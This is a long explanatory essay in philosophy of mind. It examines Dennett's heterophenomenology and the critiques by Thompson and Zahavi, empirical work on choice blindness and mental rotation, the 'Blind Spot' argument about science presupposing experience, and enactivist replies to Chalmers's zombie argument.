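Lutz's team sorted their trials by what four people said about feeling ready. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) thought scientists can use such reports without assuming they are true, and that a science of consciousness needs no other access to experience. He called this method heterophenomenology, the phenomenology of another person rather than oneself. He set it out in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) and defended it for two decades against critics including Zahavi and Thompson. Both sides want scientists to take reports of experience seriously but disagree about what the reports are evidence of.

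### From sounds to a subject's world

Suppose Anna volunteers for an experiment on mental images. The researcher records her voice, button presses and brain activity, and transcribes the sounds she makes as sentences. He interprets the sentences as reports, questions and corrections that express her beliefs. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, which means explaining someone's behavior by treating them as an agent with beliefs and desires. If a remark is unclear, the researcher asks Anna what she meant.

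The researcher uses the interpreted sentences to catalogue what Anna believes about her own experience. Dennett called this her heterophenomenological world and compared it to the world of a novel. Readers can agree that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street without asking whether Holmes exists. Similarly, the researcher can establish that Anna's image was faint and turned clockwise without deciding whether there was an image.

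The researcher waits until then to ask what makes the subject believe these things. As Zahavi (2007) explains in *Killing the straw man*, he compares her beliefs with what goes on in her brain. If the two match well enough, he has discovered what she was really talking about; otherwise, she was mistaken, and he has to explain the mistake.

Dennett (2003), in *Who's On First?*, admitted that this reserve can be "somewhat creepy". If a subject ran into his laboratory to warn him that the building was on fire, he would record the belief and ask what it was like to have it. But he thought subjects got a lot in return, because the researcher lets Anna decide how things seem to her and withholds judgement only about what is actually happening inside her.

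Dennett thought that a researcher who says Anna believes something is describing her overall state rather than an object in her head. In the same way, an engine's horsepower describes the engine as a whole and is not one of its parts.

### Why Dennett thought the method left nothing out

In 1994, Levine objected that a theory of consciousness must account for experiences themselves, not merely our judgements about them. Dennett replied that if Anna has experiences she doesn't believe she has, they are as inaccessible to her as to the researcher, who loses no usable data by leaving them out. If she believes in experiences she doesn't have, the researcher needs to explain her belief. Even an experience she can't put into words has a place in the catalogue, because she can say that it is indescribable. The researcher then has to explain why she thinks so, whether or not she is right.

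Dennett's best illustration is masked priming. A researcher flashes the word "scared" on a screen and immediately covers it with a pattern. The subjects sincerely say they saw no word. But when completing a word that begins with "fri", they are more likely to choose "fright" than people who were shown "cold", who tend to choose "frigid". Either the subjects never experienced the flashed word, or they experienced it and instantly forgot it.

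Nothing the subjects can now find in their experience favours one explanation over the other. The heterophenomenologist records that there seemed to be no word and leaves the choice between the explanations to later theory. If researchers found that, in all other circumstances, people could pick up the relevant feature of a word only when they were conscious of it, this would be some reason to think that the subjects had experienced the word and forgotten it. The subjects would then learn this about themselves from the theory.

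Chalmers preferred to accept reports as a guide to experience unless there is a specific reason to doubt them, a policy that the psychologist Max Velmans calls critical phenomenology. Dennett challenged them both to describe an experiment that this policy allows and heterophenomenology forbids. Chalmers conceded that the two allow the same experiments, but said they differ in how to interpret the results. In his view, researchers use reports to learn about experience, whereas in Dennett's, they have to explain the catalogue of beliefs itself.

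### Experience and beliefs about experience

In *Look again*, Thompson (2006) rejects the first half of Dennett's dilemma. He thinks people often have experiences they don't believe they have, such as moods, fleeting emotions and absorption in a skilled activity. Anna may feel low all morning and realize it only when a friend asks how she is. Her mood was accessible, because she could have noticed it earlier if she had paid attention. A researcher who records only the beliefs Anna already has therefore misses data that a good interviewer could obtain.

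Dennett could reply that Anna's belief about her mood enters the catalogue as soon as she notices the mood. This keeps the catalogue complete only if the researcher asks the right questions, and it leaves open whether she felt low before her friend asked. Thompson would say that she did, without attending to it. Dennett could say that she has only now formed a belief about her morning, and no further report from her could show which philosopher is right.

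Thompson also thinks experience rarely has the form of a belief. Someone who believes something takes a proposition to be true, such as that her arm is moving. But a person reaching for her tea usually feels herself reach without making any judgement about it. If researchers took only her beliefs as their data, they would leave out much of what phenomenologists mean by the lived body.

Thompson quotes with approval a passage in which Piccinini asks why Dennett assumes that reports always express beliefs *about* mental states. When Anna says "I'm furious", she may be expressing her anger directly. Piccinini proposes that researchers first establish, as far as they can, which state a report expresses, and then treat the report as information about that state. In a blog post, *A Note on Heterophenomenology*, he adds that their conclusions should depend on all the linguistic, behavioural and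 neurological evidence.

This policy is better than Dennett's because it lets researchers decide case by case. It works well for anger, which also shows in a person's face and behaviour, but it is harder to apply to a faint mental image, where the report may be almost the only evidence that there was anything to express.

Zahavi doubts that heterophenomenology is as neutral as Dennett claimed. Dennett said the method leaves open whether people have experiences, but he also argued that having an experience is nothing more than judging that one is having it. He therefore thought it presumptuous to claim that infants experience anything. Dennett defended neutrality by pointing out that people can be wrong about their own minds. Zahavi answers that mammograms can also be wrong, but doctors do not therefore stay neutral about whether breast cancer exists.

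Dennett could distinguish the method from his own theory, and he did say that many theories were compatible with the method. A researcher can catalogue subjects' beliefs about their experience and still reject Dennett's explanation of them. But his choice of data is not entirely neutral, because if those beliefs are all that a science of consciousness has to explain, then a theory that explains them is complete, whatever it leaves out about experience.

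### Is phenomenology introspection?

Dennett presented his method as a replacement for Husserl's, which he described as a special technique of introspection. He complained that phenomenologists study only themselves and have never agreed on a method. In *Who's On First?* he called research in which one person is both experimenter and subject "lone-wolf autophenomenology". He allowed that scientists can get ideas by trying an experiment on themselves, but said they must then test those ideas on other people.

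Zahavi replies that this is not what phenomenologists do. In *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901), which founded the tradition, Husserl attacks the idea that logic is a branch of psychology, develops a theory of parts and wholes, and analyzes how pictures represent things. Later phenomenologists disputed many of his conclusions, but Zahavi knows of none who did so by claiming to have introspected better.

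The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that phenomenology is impossible because nobody could settle a dispute over whether a certain blue is the purest anyone can see. According to Zahavi, phenomenologists study what distinguishes whole types of experience, such as perceiving, remembering and imagining, rather than making claims like the one about blue. They do this by attending to how things appear. For example, they describe how wine tastes different from water by paying attention to the wine and the water. Anyone who learns to do this can check and correct the description.

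Dennett also compared his neutrality about reports to Husserl's epoché, but the two suspend different things. Dennett's researcher suspends judgement about whether Anna's reports are true. Husserl's phenomenologist stops taking the world for granted so that she can study how it appears in her own experience, and she does not doubt that it appears.

Zahavi's reply is effective against Dennett's picture of Husserl, but it is a weaker defense of neurophenomenology. Zahavi says that phenomenologists are not trying to establish what a given individual is experiencing right now, but Lutz's team needed to know this on every trial. Their work still meets Dennett's standard, because they studied other people and compared the descriptions with independent measurements. Dennett concluded that they were doing heterophenomenology, though they called it something else.

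### Skills the researcher relies on

Thompson answers that heterophenomenology is not enough by itself. Before a subject can report on a mental image, she has to turn her attention to it, and nobody else can do this for her. The researcher has to tell her what to attend to and talk with her about it, which means addressing her as "you" rather than observing her as a chemist observes a reaction. Thompson therefore considers the method at least partly second-person. He calls it incomplete because Dennett says nothing about how subjects could learn to attend to their experience and describe it more precisely.

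Part of this dispute is about words. By "third-person", Dennett meant that scientists must not rely on themselves as their only subjects, and he described experiments in which subjects make suggestions and tell the experimenter what the experience is like. He also allowed that training might help subjects express themselves. But the idea of training subjects came from outside his method, and Thompson fairly complains that Dennett did little to develop it.

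Zahavi and Thompson also argue that the researcher relies on his own experience. He knows what Anna means by "faint" or "painful" because he has seen faint things and felt pain. Zahavi doubts that someone without any such experience of their own would think to attribute mental states to others. Velmans, in *Heterophenomenology versus Critical Phenomenology*, likewise holds that experimenters' accounts of other people rest first of all on their own experience.

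Thompson wrote in 2001 that one person can empathize with another's sensations only if their bodies are of a similar type. Dennett asked whether this meant that men cannot study the consciousness of women, or that researchers with no ear for music cannot study musicians. He proposed finding out by comparing the results of researchers who share the relevant experience with the results of those who don't. This is a good answer to claims about particular experiences, since a deaf scientist, for instance, can study hearing. But she also sees and feels, so her success would not show that someone with no experience at all could understand what subjects' reports were about.

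### Turning a shape in the mind

Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler published an experiment in 1971 that became a test case for both sides. They showed people pairs of line drawings of solid shapes. The subjects pressed one button if the drawings showed the same shape from different angles, and another if they showed different shapes. When the shapes matched, response time increased linearly with the angle between them. For practised subjects, each additional 60 degrees added about a second. Most people say they solve the task by rotating one of the shapes in their "mind's eye".

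Psychologists disagreed about what the brain was doing. Stephen Kosslyn argued that it uses picture-like representations, in which the arrangement of the parts corresponds to that of the object's parts. Zenon Pylyshyn argued that it uses something more like sentences. On his account, people use their knowledge of how things look as they turn to simulate what they would see.

Dennett thought that if Pylyshyn was right and the brain contains no images, then people who say they are rotating one are producing "unwitting fictions". Thompson disagrees. When Anna says she pictured one of the shapes turning, she is describing what she did, not how her brain did it. A computer can store a photograph of a round plate as a string of digits, and the photograph still shows a round plate. Similarly, Anna may visualize a turning shape even if nothing in her brain is shaped like it or turns.

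Calling her report false because her brain contains no picture assumes that visualizing something requires a picture in the brain. Thompson calls this assumption analytical isomorphism and thinks Dennett relies on it without good reason.

Dennett also used the experiment to argue that scientists don't simply trust reports. If Shepard and Kosslyn had believed their subjects, he said, they would not have needed their experiments. But the experiments were about how the subjects produced their answers. Someone could doubt that this process involved images and still accept that the subjects had visualized a turning shape. For this reason, the philosopher Alvin Goldman recommends that researchers avoid, wherever possible, interpreting reports as claims about the brain's inner workings.

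In a later, subtler defence, Dennett agreed that Anna makes no deliberate claim about her brain, but thought she might unwittingly refer to something in it. A healer who says that demons have entered a patient may be referring to bacteria without knowing it, and whether we say he was right is a matter of judgement. Dennett thought that whether people really rotate mental images is also a matter of judgement.

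The comparison is weaker than it looks. The healer is trying to name the cause of an illness, so a discovery about its cause can correct him. Anna is describing how the task went for her. If she also claimed that the turning image had *caused* her answer, evidence about her brain could show she was wrong.

Thompson does not think such descriptions are always correct either. Following Husserl, he argues that visualizing something consists in mentally enacting a possible perception of it, and is not like looking at a picture in one's head. The subjects in Shepard and Metzler's task really are looking at drawings, so it is natural to talk about rotating an image. But on Thompson's account, someone who said she had inspected an inner picture would have misdescribed her experience.

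If a subject said that visualizing was like looking at a picture, Thompson would correct her by describing visualizing more carefully. If she insisted that hers was like that, it is hard to see what could settle the matter, and here Dennett's demand for outside evidence has some force. Thompson generally accepts such evidence, since neurophenomenologists want brain data and descriptions to constrain each other. He objects only to testing a description by whether the brain's representations share the form of what the subject describes.

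### How far to trust a report

Johansson's experiment with switched photographs is the best-known evidence that sincere reports can be wrong. He published it in 2005 with Lars Hall and other colleagues in Sweden. Each of 120 people chose one face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women, and the experimenter switched the photographs by sleight of hand in three of the trials. The subjects noticed 13 per cent of the switches at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent.

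The researchers called this choice blindness. Some subjects justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the explanations of real and switched choices were. Of the subjects who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent said, when asked, that they would notice such a switch.

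Hall and Johansson found the same effect with taste and smell. In a 2010 study, supermarket shoppers sampled two jams or two teas and chose one. The researchers then secretly swapped the two, so that shoppers who thought they were trying their choice again were given the other one. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, many shoppers did not notice the swap.

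These results support Dennett's caution, because the subjects were sincere and their false explanations sounded just like true ones. But the subjects were explaining *why* they had chosen something, which is not a description of experience in Thompson's sense. The jam experiments come closer to what he means. A shopper who tastes grapefruit and calls it the jam she preferred may be describing the present taste accurately while misremembering the earlier one.

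Subjects in the study by Petitmengin's group detected most of the switches after a guided interview, so this blindness is not inevitable. This supports Thompson's claim that people can gain better access to their experience with suitable help. But researchers would have to compare the interview with an equally long conversation about the photographs to show that the technique makes the difference, and not the extra time spent on the faces.

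Later studies have repeated and refined the basic finding. In 2017, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues in Argentina secretly changed people's answers to questions about politics. People were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they didn't notice the change, so they may have registered something they did not report. In 2022, Lucas Lachaud, Baptiste Jacquet and Jean Baratgin found that experienced meditators detected more switched faces than non-meditators. This fits the idea that attention can be trained, but people who take up meditation may have been more attentive to begin with.

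These researchers could all identify mistakes because they knew what the subjects had originally chosen. There is no such record of how a mood felt or whether a mental image was faint. The interview study supports the phenomenologists, because guidance improved the subjects' performance, but it also supports Dennett, because the evidence for this came from the sort of independent check he asked for.

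### The exchange of 2011

Dennett and Thompson debated their methods in a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* about *Mind in Life*. In *Editorial* (2011), Schlicht wrote that it remained to be seen whether the enactive approach was as revolutionary as most of its defenders claimed. Dennett thought it was not. In *Shall we tango?* (2011), he praised Thompson's scholarship but described the ideas as, at best, valuable corrections to oversimplified textbook views. He said Thompson's method was really heterophenomenology, and offered to call it "second-person heterophenomenology" if Thompson would adopt it.

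Thompson replied that no substantive difference between their methods would remain if Dennett's now met four conditions:

1. It permits researchers to use first-person methods for examining experience.
2. It encourages them to do so where this is useful, for example when they want to relate moment-to-moment changes in experience to brain activity on each trial.
3. Researchers treat descriptive reports as putting the experience itself into words, not as expressing beliefs about it, unless they have good reason to interpret them otherwise.
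4. They do not judge whether a report is true by asking whether its content matches the form of the brain's representations.

Dennett could easily have accepted the first two, since he had already welcomed training and careful interviews. To accept the fourth, he would have had to give up his conclusion about mental rotation, but he could still have insisted on independent evidence. The third would have been the hardest for him to accept, because his argument that the method leaves nothing out depends on treating beliefs as the data.

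Dennett and Thompson would have disagreed about what they were studying even with all four conditions in place and the same trained subjects, questions and recordings. Dennett would have considered the work finished once a theory explained everything Anna says and believes about picturing the shape. He denied that experience has the special inner qualities people think it has, a position close to what philosophers now call illusionism. Thompson would still want to know how a living body comes to visualize anything, in the sense that there is something it is like for Anna to do so.

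## The Blind Spot argument that science presupposes experience

Since his exchange with Dennett, Thompson has argued that science depends on experience and so cannot treat experience as a doubtful extra. He developed the argument with two physicists, Adam Frank and Marcelo Gleiser, first in a 2019 essay for Aeon magazine, *The blind spot*, and then in a 2024 book, *The Blind Spot*.

The title *The Blind Spot* refers to the place where the optic nerve leaves the eye. That part of the retina can't detect light, but vision depends on the nerve that passes through it. Frank and colleagues think experience plays a similar role in science. It makes observation and measurement possible, but scientists overlook it because they attend to what they observe and measure.

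*The Blind Spot* criticizes a philosophy it calls scientific materialism. This philosophy combines objectivism, the claim that science describes the world as it is apart from any mind, with physicalism, the claim that physical reality is all there is. In *What Science Forgets* (Nautilus, 2024), an interview with all three authors, Frank says the fault lies in this philosophy and not in science itself.

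### From felt warmth to moving molecules

The argument has four steps:

1. Measurement and theory begin in experience. Someone has to notice things, compare them and read the instruments.
2. Scientists draw abstractions from experience. They set aside what people cannot always agree on, such as how things taste or feel, and build mathematical models.
3. People take the abstractions for what is real and come to regard experience as secondary.
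4. Experience then looks like an anomaly, because the models leave it out and nobody can say how it arises from what they describe.

The Blind Spot accepts the first two steps, which describe how science works. It places the error at step 3 and holds that step 4 results from it.

*The Blind Spot* uses temperature as its main example. Before thermometers, people knew hot and cold by touch. The first thermometer makers had to assume that these sensations were a guide to something and that others could share them. They noticed that liquids expand when heated, so they sealed liquids in glass tubes and used the changes in volume to rank things from colder to hotter. They also found that some events, such as water boiling, always seemed to happen at the same level, and they used these as fixed points for a numerical scale.

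The fixed points varied more than scientists had thought, since water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain than at sea level. Scientists therefore had to create constant conditions artificially, in what the philosopher Robert Crease calls "the workshop", the shared equipment and places that let people produce the same result repeatedly.

All this happened before anyone had an established theory of temperature. In the nineteenth century, physicists developed thermodynamics and used it to define temperature without mentioning mercury or any other particular substance. Later they redefined it as the average motion of molecules or atoms.

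Frank and colleagues accept all these advances. They think it is a mistake, however, to conclude that temperature as physicists define it is more fundamental than the felt warmth people started from. Someone who draws this conclusion stops counting warmth as objective and then has to explain where the sensation comes from. Thompson writes in Nautilus that abstraction is essential to science, and that the problem begins when people forget what they abstracted from.

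Levine thought that moving molecules explain heat completely because our earlier notion of heat consisted entirely of its causal role. The history of thermometry suggests that the notion became purely causal because physicists set aside the feeling of warmth, long before they explained heat. Nagel had already observed that science advances by leaving particular points of view behind. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson add that the experiences physicists set aside are no less real than what they kept.

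But the same history shows why people came to trust thermometers more than their hands. In the seventeenth century, John Locke pointed out that the same water can feel warm to one hand and cold to the other, whereas a thermometer gives a single reading. Someone still has to look at the thermometer, so science cannot do without experience, but an instrument can correct the sensations its makers relied on. "More fundamental" can also mean only that one thing explains more than another. The motion of molecules explains why hot tea burns the tongue, melts butter and expands mercury, and a physicist can say so without calling warmth unreal. Step 3 is an error only when people claim more than this.

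### Husserl and Whitehead on abstraction

*The Blind Spot* takes its diagnosis from two philosophers trained as mathematicians. In *The Crisis of European Sciences*, which he began to publish in 1936, Husserl argued that since Galileo people had covertly substituted the nature of mathematical physics for the world they perceive and live in. He called this perceived world the life-world and thought that all science grows out of it.

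Husserl charged that people who think the laws of physics describe what nature is in itself "take for true being what is actually a method". Galileo's law that all bodies fall with the same acceleration holds exactly only where there is no air resistance. The ideal gas law describes molecules that take up no room and neither attract nor repel one another, and no such gas exists. In the first chapter of *The Blind Spot*, Frank and colleagues conclude that these laws are tools for predicting, by closer and closer approximation, how real things behave.

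This is right about ideal gases, but it does not show that molecules are fictions too. In 1873, the physicist Johannes van der Waals improved the gas law by allowing for the size of molecules and the attraction between them. The improvement worked because real molecules, unlike ideal ones, have a size and attract one another. A model can therefore simplify things that exist.

Tom Clark, a long-standing advocate of a science-based worldview, argues in *Review of The Blind Spot, Part 1* (2024) that scientists do not generally confuse their theories with the world. In Nautilus, Thompson gives an example of this confusion, the common claim that free will is an illusion because the universe is a deterministic system. He replies that people who say this are describing a model whose quantities have infinitely precise values, and that nothing in the actual universe allows such precision. The example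 shows that some people do make the mistake, but they make it when they say what science implies for human life, which a physicist at work may never do.

In *The Concept of Nature* (1920), the British philosopher Alfred North Whitehead objected to what he called the bifurcation of nature, the division of nature into the things we are aware of, such as the red of a sunset, and the hidden particles that supposedly cause our awareness. Segall (2024), in *Review of "The Blind Spot"*, quotes a later passage in which Whitehead argues that if this division leaves scent and song only in the mind, poets who praise the rose and the nightingale should congratulate themselves instead. Whitehead wanted scientists to study how everything we perceive is connected, with the red and the light waves as parts of one nature.

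He also criticised the "fallacy of misplaced concreteness", which is mistaking the abstract for the concrete. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson find both errors in the "block universe", an interpretation of relativity on which all events exist in a four-dimensional whole and time does not flow. They side with the philosopher Henri Bergson, who argued against Einstein in Paris in 1922 that clock time means nothing apart from the experience of duration. Clark replies that our experiences are in the universe too, however physicists conceive it, so the theory does not split nature in two. Experiences of time passing can be real even if time does not pass as it seems to. This defends the physics well, but it assumes that experience has a place in the physical world, and the hard problem is how it could have one.

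*The Blind Spot* also accuses integrated information theory of misplaced concreteness. This theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, a measure of how the parts of a system causally depend on one another. In *Review of The Blind Spot, Part 2* (2024), Clark answers that scientists are entitled to claim that an abstract description and a concrete one refer to the same thing. He is right that such a claim need not be fallacious, since physicists made a claim of this kind when they identified temperature with molecular motion. Whether the theory's identity claim is true is a separate question, which the charge of misplaced concreteness does not settle.

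### "Life can be known only by life"

Thompson had made a similar argument about biology in *Mind in Life*, drawing on the philosopher Hans Jonas. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), Jonas imagined a purely mathematical intelligence that could follow every particle into and out of an organism. He thought it would see only a pattern in the flow of matter, like a wave travelling through water, and would miss that the organism is an individual with a stake in its own survival. Jonas argued that human beings recognize this because they are such individuals themselves, and concluded that "life can be known only by life".

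Thompson reads this as a transcendental claim about what makes our biological knowledge possible. He holds that only a living being can recognize the pattern of a thing that produces itself and adapts to its surroundings. Newen objected that Thompson had not clearly distinguished knowledge in general from empathic knowledge. Perhaps someone has to be alive to empathize with an organism, but not to know that it is one. Newen also thought that philosophers had good reasons to abandon transcendental arguments, one being Kant's commitment to unknowable things in themselves.

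Thompson replied that his claim is about recognizing the pattern in the first place, with or without empathy. He also pointed out that he follows Husserl and Merleau-Ponty, who rejected the idea of unknowable things in themselves. For them, the transcendental subject is the ordinary person, considered as someone to whom things appear, and not a second self outside nature.

This answers the objections to Kant, but Newen's distinction still has force. A chemist can measure whether something meets Thompson's own criteria for minimal life, and there seems to be no reason a nonliving intelligence couldn't do the same. Jonas may be right that we single out this pattern because we are alive and it matters to us. But what leads people to notice something can differ from what they need in order to know it.

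The claim also changes between the two books. In *Mind in Life* the knower must be alive, whereas Frank and colleagues write that biologists must rely on their own *experience* of being alive. These claims are equivalent only if the knower's living body is also a lived body.

### Three ways in which experience could come first

The Blind Spot refers to the "primacy" of experience or consciousness, which could mean several things. One possible meaning is that experience comes first in the order of knowing, in that people learn about everything else by starting from experience and returning to it to check their results. The history of temperature illustrates this.

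Experience could also be a condition for anything to appear at all, so that nothing could be an object for anyone without it. Philosophers mean this when they say that consciousness has a transcendental status. Unlike a claim about the order of knowing, this claim is not about where scientists begin or what counts as evidence, and it applies as much to advanced physics as to the first touch of something hot.

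Finally, experience would come first in the order of being if everything else consisted of it or depended on it to exist. Idealists believe this. Panpsychists hold the related view that experience is a basic feature of matter.

Frank, Gleiser and Thompson argue that experience has primacy in knowing and in appearing, but decline to assert that it has primacy in being. Closer to Truth's *Frank/Gleiser/Thompson's "The Blind Spot"* quotes them as writing that there is "no way to step outside consciousness and measure it against something else". They add that this does not mean the universe is made of consciousness. They also insist on a "primacy of embodiment", because the experience we know depends on a living body. Since that body also appears within experience, they call the relationship a strange loop.

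Statements about the distant past test this position, because the Earth formed long before anyone could experience it. In a talk transcribed by a contributor to The Philosophy Forum, Thompson says he has no objection to such statements as claims about past facts, but that if one takes away the life-world, they lose their sense and are neither true nor false. On the most plausible reading, he means that a sentence about the Earth has no meaning without beings who can understand it. That seems right, but the Earth's formation did not depend on anyone understanding it.

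The argument strongly supports the primacy of experience in knowing, since every measurement ends with someone perceiving a result. Primacy in appearing is hard to deny because whatever appears has to appear to someone, but for the same reason it implies little about the things that appear. Neither supports primacy in being, as *The Blind Spot* accepts.

### What comes first in knowing need not come first in nature

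Clark grants that nobody can step outside experience, but he denies that this makes experience more fundamental in nature or puts it beyond explanation. The Blind Spot also denies that experience is more fundamental in nature, so the dispute is about explanation. The Blind Spot argues that any account of consciousness in terms of an object, such as the brain, presupposes consciousness, because we can pick out objects only through consciousness. Clark replies that experience could still arise from conditions that involve no mind.

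Clark's reply is stronger if we distinguish what a person needs in order to give an explanation from what the explanation assumes. Physiologists have to breathe while they explain breathing, but this does not make the explanation circular. Similarly, a neuroscientist needs experience to study the brain, but her theory might not include it as a premise. Frank, Gleiser and Thompson could answer that breathing is one more thing that appears to us, whereas experience is how anything appears to us at all. This difference is real, but it does not show where the neuroscientist's explanation would have to fail.

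*The Blind Spot* also argues that scientists arrived at their models by leaving subjectivity out, so anyone who tries to derive subjectivity from those models is looking for something that was removed at the start. Clark objects that theorists of consciousness are trying to explain experience, not to exclude it. That is true of their aims, but the argument is about the concepts they have to work with.

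Even so, a theory can sometimes explain what its basic concepts leave out. A description of single molecules does not mention the pressure of a gas, but physicists can derive the pressure from it. To show that experience is different, the Blind Spot argument needs the kind of reason Levine and Chalmers gave, namely that there is more to experience than a causal role. The argument therefore relies on the explanatory gap and cannot replace the case for it. It adds a history of how physical concepts came to leave experience out.

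The 2019 essay also turns Hempel's dilemma, which Hanna and Thompson had used, against physicalism. Frank and colleagues argue that if "physical" refers to current science, physicalism is false, because experience exists and current science includes no account of it. If the word refers to some future physics, they argue, physicalism is empty. A physicalist can reject the first claim, because the lack of a physical account of something does not show that it isn't physical. Lightning, for example, was an electrical discharge before anyone had a theory of electricity.

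Clark suggests that experience is a model of the world that guides behaviour. In Nautilus, Thompson criticizes the related idea that the reality we perceive is a "controlled hallucination" produced by the brain. He objects that if this were literally true, the brain that scientists observe would be part of the hallucination, and they would have no right to appeal to a physical brain. This objection works against the word "hallucination" but is less effective against Clark, because a model can represent something real, including a brain.

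Matthew Segall, who is much more sympathetic to the book, criticizes it from the opposite direction. He regrets that it ignores Whitehead's later philosophy, in which reality consists of experiential processes. In a written reply, Thompson said that he and his co-authors had set out to criticize a worldview, not to argue for an alternative metaphysics, and that they were planning another book with a positive account of nature.

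Segall also asked how Thompson and his co-authors could say that the Earth "really" goes around the Sun if models are not reality. Thompson answered that the Sun-centred model is the better one and that, relative to it, the Earth really does. This lets them accept the results of astronomy. But a realist will ask what makes the model better, if not that it comes closer to how the planets actually move. The essay's answer is that tests show which models work but don't reveal nature apart from our ways of observing and acting on it.

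In Footnotes2Plato's *Discussing The Blind Spot with Gregg Henriques* (2024), Segall remarks that *The Blind Spot* notes the tension in the strange loop without fully resolving it. Much of the tension disappears if the loop contains two different kinds of dependence. People know their bodies through experience, and their experience depends on their bodies to exist. *The Blind Spot* compares scientists to map-makers who have forgotten to take account of themselves. Suppose a map-maker draws her own house on a map and keeps the map in the house. This is no paradox, because being on a map is different from being in a house.

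### The scientist's own body

The Blind Spot argument brings the scientist's body into the body–body problem. Biologists use their lived bodies to learn about living bodies, by looking, touching and handling instruments. Husserl's account of the lived body as the "here" of perception applies in the laboratory too, where someone has to lean over to read the thermometer. Biological knowledge of the living body therefore presupposes the lived body. This gives Thompson a reason not to treat the living body as the real one and the lived body as a mere appearance.

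Because it holds that science presupposes experience, *The Blind Spot* also restates the question about the brain. According to Closer to Truth, it replaces the question of how the brain generates consciousness with the question of how the brain as an object that scientists perceive relates to the brain as part of what makes perceiving possible. This is close to the body–body problem, with the brain in place of the whole body, and the book presents neurophenomenology as the strongest attempt so far to study it. Like the philosopher Michel Bitbol, the book uses the primacy of experience to question the hard problem itself.

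The argument does not help decide which living bodies are lived bodies. Segall read *The Blind Spot* as saying that all organisms have some degree of conscious experience, and Thompson corrected him in a reply. The book claims only that all organisms engage in sense-making, and it does not discuss how sense-making relates to feeling. Every scientist has experience, so the fact that science presupposes experience cannot show whether a bacterium has any, or why a living body should.

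## Whether a living human body could lack experience

To ask why a living body should have experience, philosophers often imagine one that has none. A zombie copy of Anna would match her molecule for molecule. It would digest its tea, blush and complain about the cold, but it would have no experience. In Husserl's terms, it would be a *Körper* without being a *Leib*. If such a copy is possible, even a complete account of Anna's living body leaves out what makes it a lived one. Enactivists have therefore tried to show that zombies make less sense than they seem to.

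### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers sets out the zombie argument step by step in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. P stands for all the truths of microphysics, and Q stands for some truth about experience, such as that Anna tastes her tea.

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
2. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
3. If it is possible, materialism is false.
4. Therefore, materialism is false.

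Few philosophers dispute the third premise. Materialists think the physical facts determine all the facts, and they would be wrong if a world could match ours in every physical detail and still differ in experience.

Chalmers calls a hypothesis "conceivable" if even a perfect reasoner could not rule it out by reasoning alone. Seeing no contradiction at first isn't enough, since people also fail to notice that complicated mathematical claims are false. Chalmers thinks zombies are conceivable in this sense because physical concepts describe only structure and dynamics. A contradiction could arise only if the concept of experience were also a concept of structure or function, and he argues that it isn't.

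The second premise is more controversial, because people can apparently conceive of impossible things, such as water that is not H2O. Chalmers treats this case as Kripke treated heat. The person is imagining a possible world where some other liquid fills the lakes and looks like water, and misdescribes it as a world where water is not H2O. This explanation does not work for zombies, for the same reason that Kripke's did not work for pain.

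Chalmers allows one possible exception to his argument, which concerns the nature of physical properties. Physics describes what mass does, such as resist acceleration, but perhaps not what mass is in itself. If the basic physical properties have a hidden nature that gives rise to experience, then people who imagine zombies keep the structure of physics but leave out that nature. This view is called Russellian monism, after Bertrand Russell. Chalmers concludes that either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

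According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers hold that zombies are at least conceivable, and some that they are possible. Hanna and Thompson denied that zombies are either conceivable or possible.

### Whether the copy's body is Anna's

Hanna and Thompson argued that a true duplicate of Anna's body must share its other physical properties and also be *her* body. Anna lives through her actual body, so every true duplicate must also be a lived body and therefore have experience.

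They accused Chalmers of switching terms without noticing. He starts with "her body", which refers to a *Leib*, and then treats it as the body that a name or description picks out, which is only a *Körper*. The switch matters because no description can replace words like "my" and "her" without losing meaning. For example, Anna could read a complete description of her body in a medical file and not realize that it was hers.

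This reply begs the question. Chalmers needs only a world where P is true and the body in Anna's place has no experience. If Hanna and Thompson reserve the word "duplicate" for bodies that belong to someone, he can describe the same world using another word. They also pointed out that, by Chalmers's own account, the physical facts do not settle what "her" refers to. Requiring the copy to be hers therefore adds a condition beyond physical duplication.

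Even if the copy had to be Anna's body, it would not follow that the copy has experience. Her body is still hers under a general anaesthetic, when she feels nothing. Hanna and Thompson would have to show that a body like hers must be lived if it is in the same physical state as hers when she is awake. Their dual-aspect animalism implies this, but the zombie argument challenges that kind of claim.

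Chalmers discusses a related objection about words like "now". A person could know every physical fact and still not know that it is 8 pm now, yet nobody concludes that the time of day is non-physical. Perhaps knowledge of experience is similar. Chalmers replies that this sort of ignorance disappears from an outside point of view, since a historian who knew all the physical facts would know what time it had been. But an outsider who knew every physical fact about Anna could still wonder what her tea tastes like.

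Hanna and Thompson were right that someone who pictures Anna's body only from outside has already left out her experience, and so can easily imagine that it is missing. This is a reason to distrust how easily we can imagine zombies, but it doesn't show that the idea of a zombie is contradictory.

### From stable objects to felt movement

Hanna and Thompson also gave a second argument, which Thompson developed in *Mind in Life* and restated in 2011. It uses Husserl's analysis of kinaesthesis, and has five steps:

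1. To see a cup as a solid thing in space, Anna has to be tacitly aware that certain movements would bring its hidden sides into view.
2. She must therefore have a tacit experience of her own body as at rest, moving or able to move.
3. So the ability to pick out stable objects through changing appearances depends on bodily experience.
4. A zombie copy of Anna would, by definition, have all her perceptual abilities.
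5. It would therefore have bodily experience, and would not be a zombie.

Hanna and Thompson added that the same appearance can go with different bodily experiences on different occasions, but always goes with one or another.

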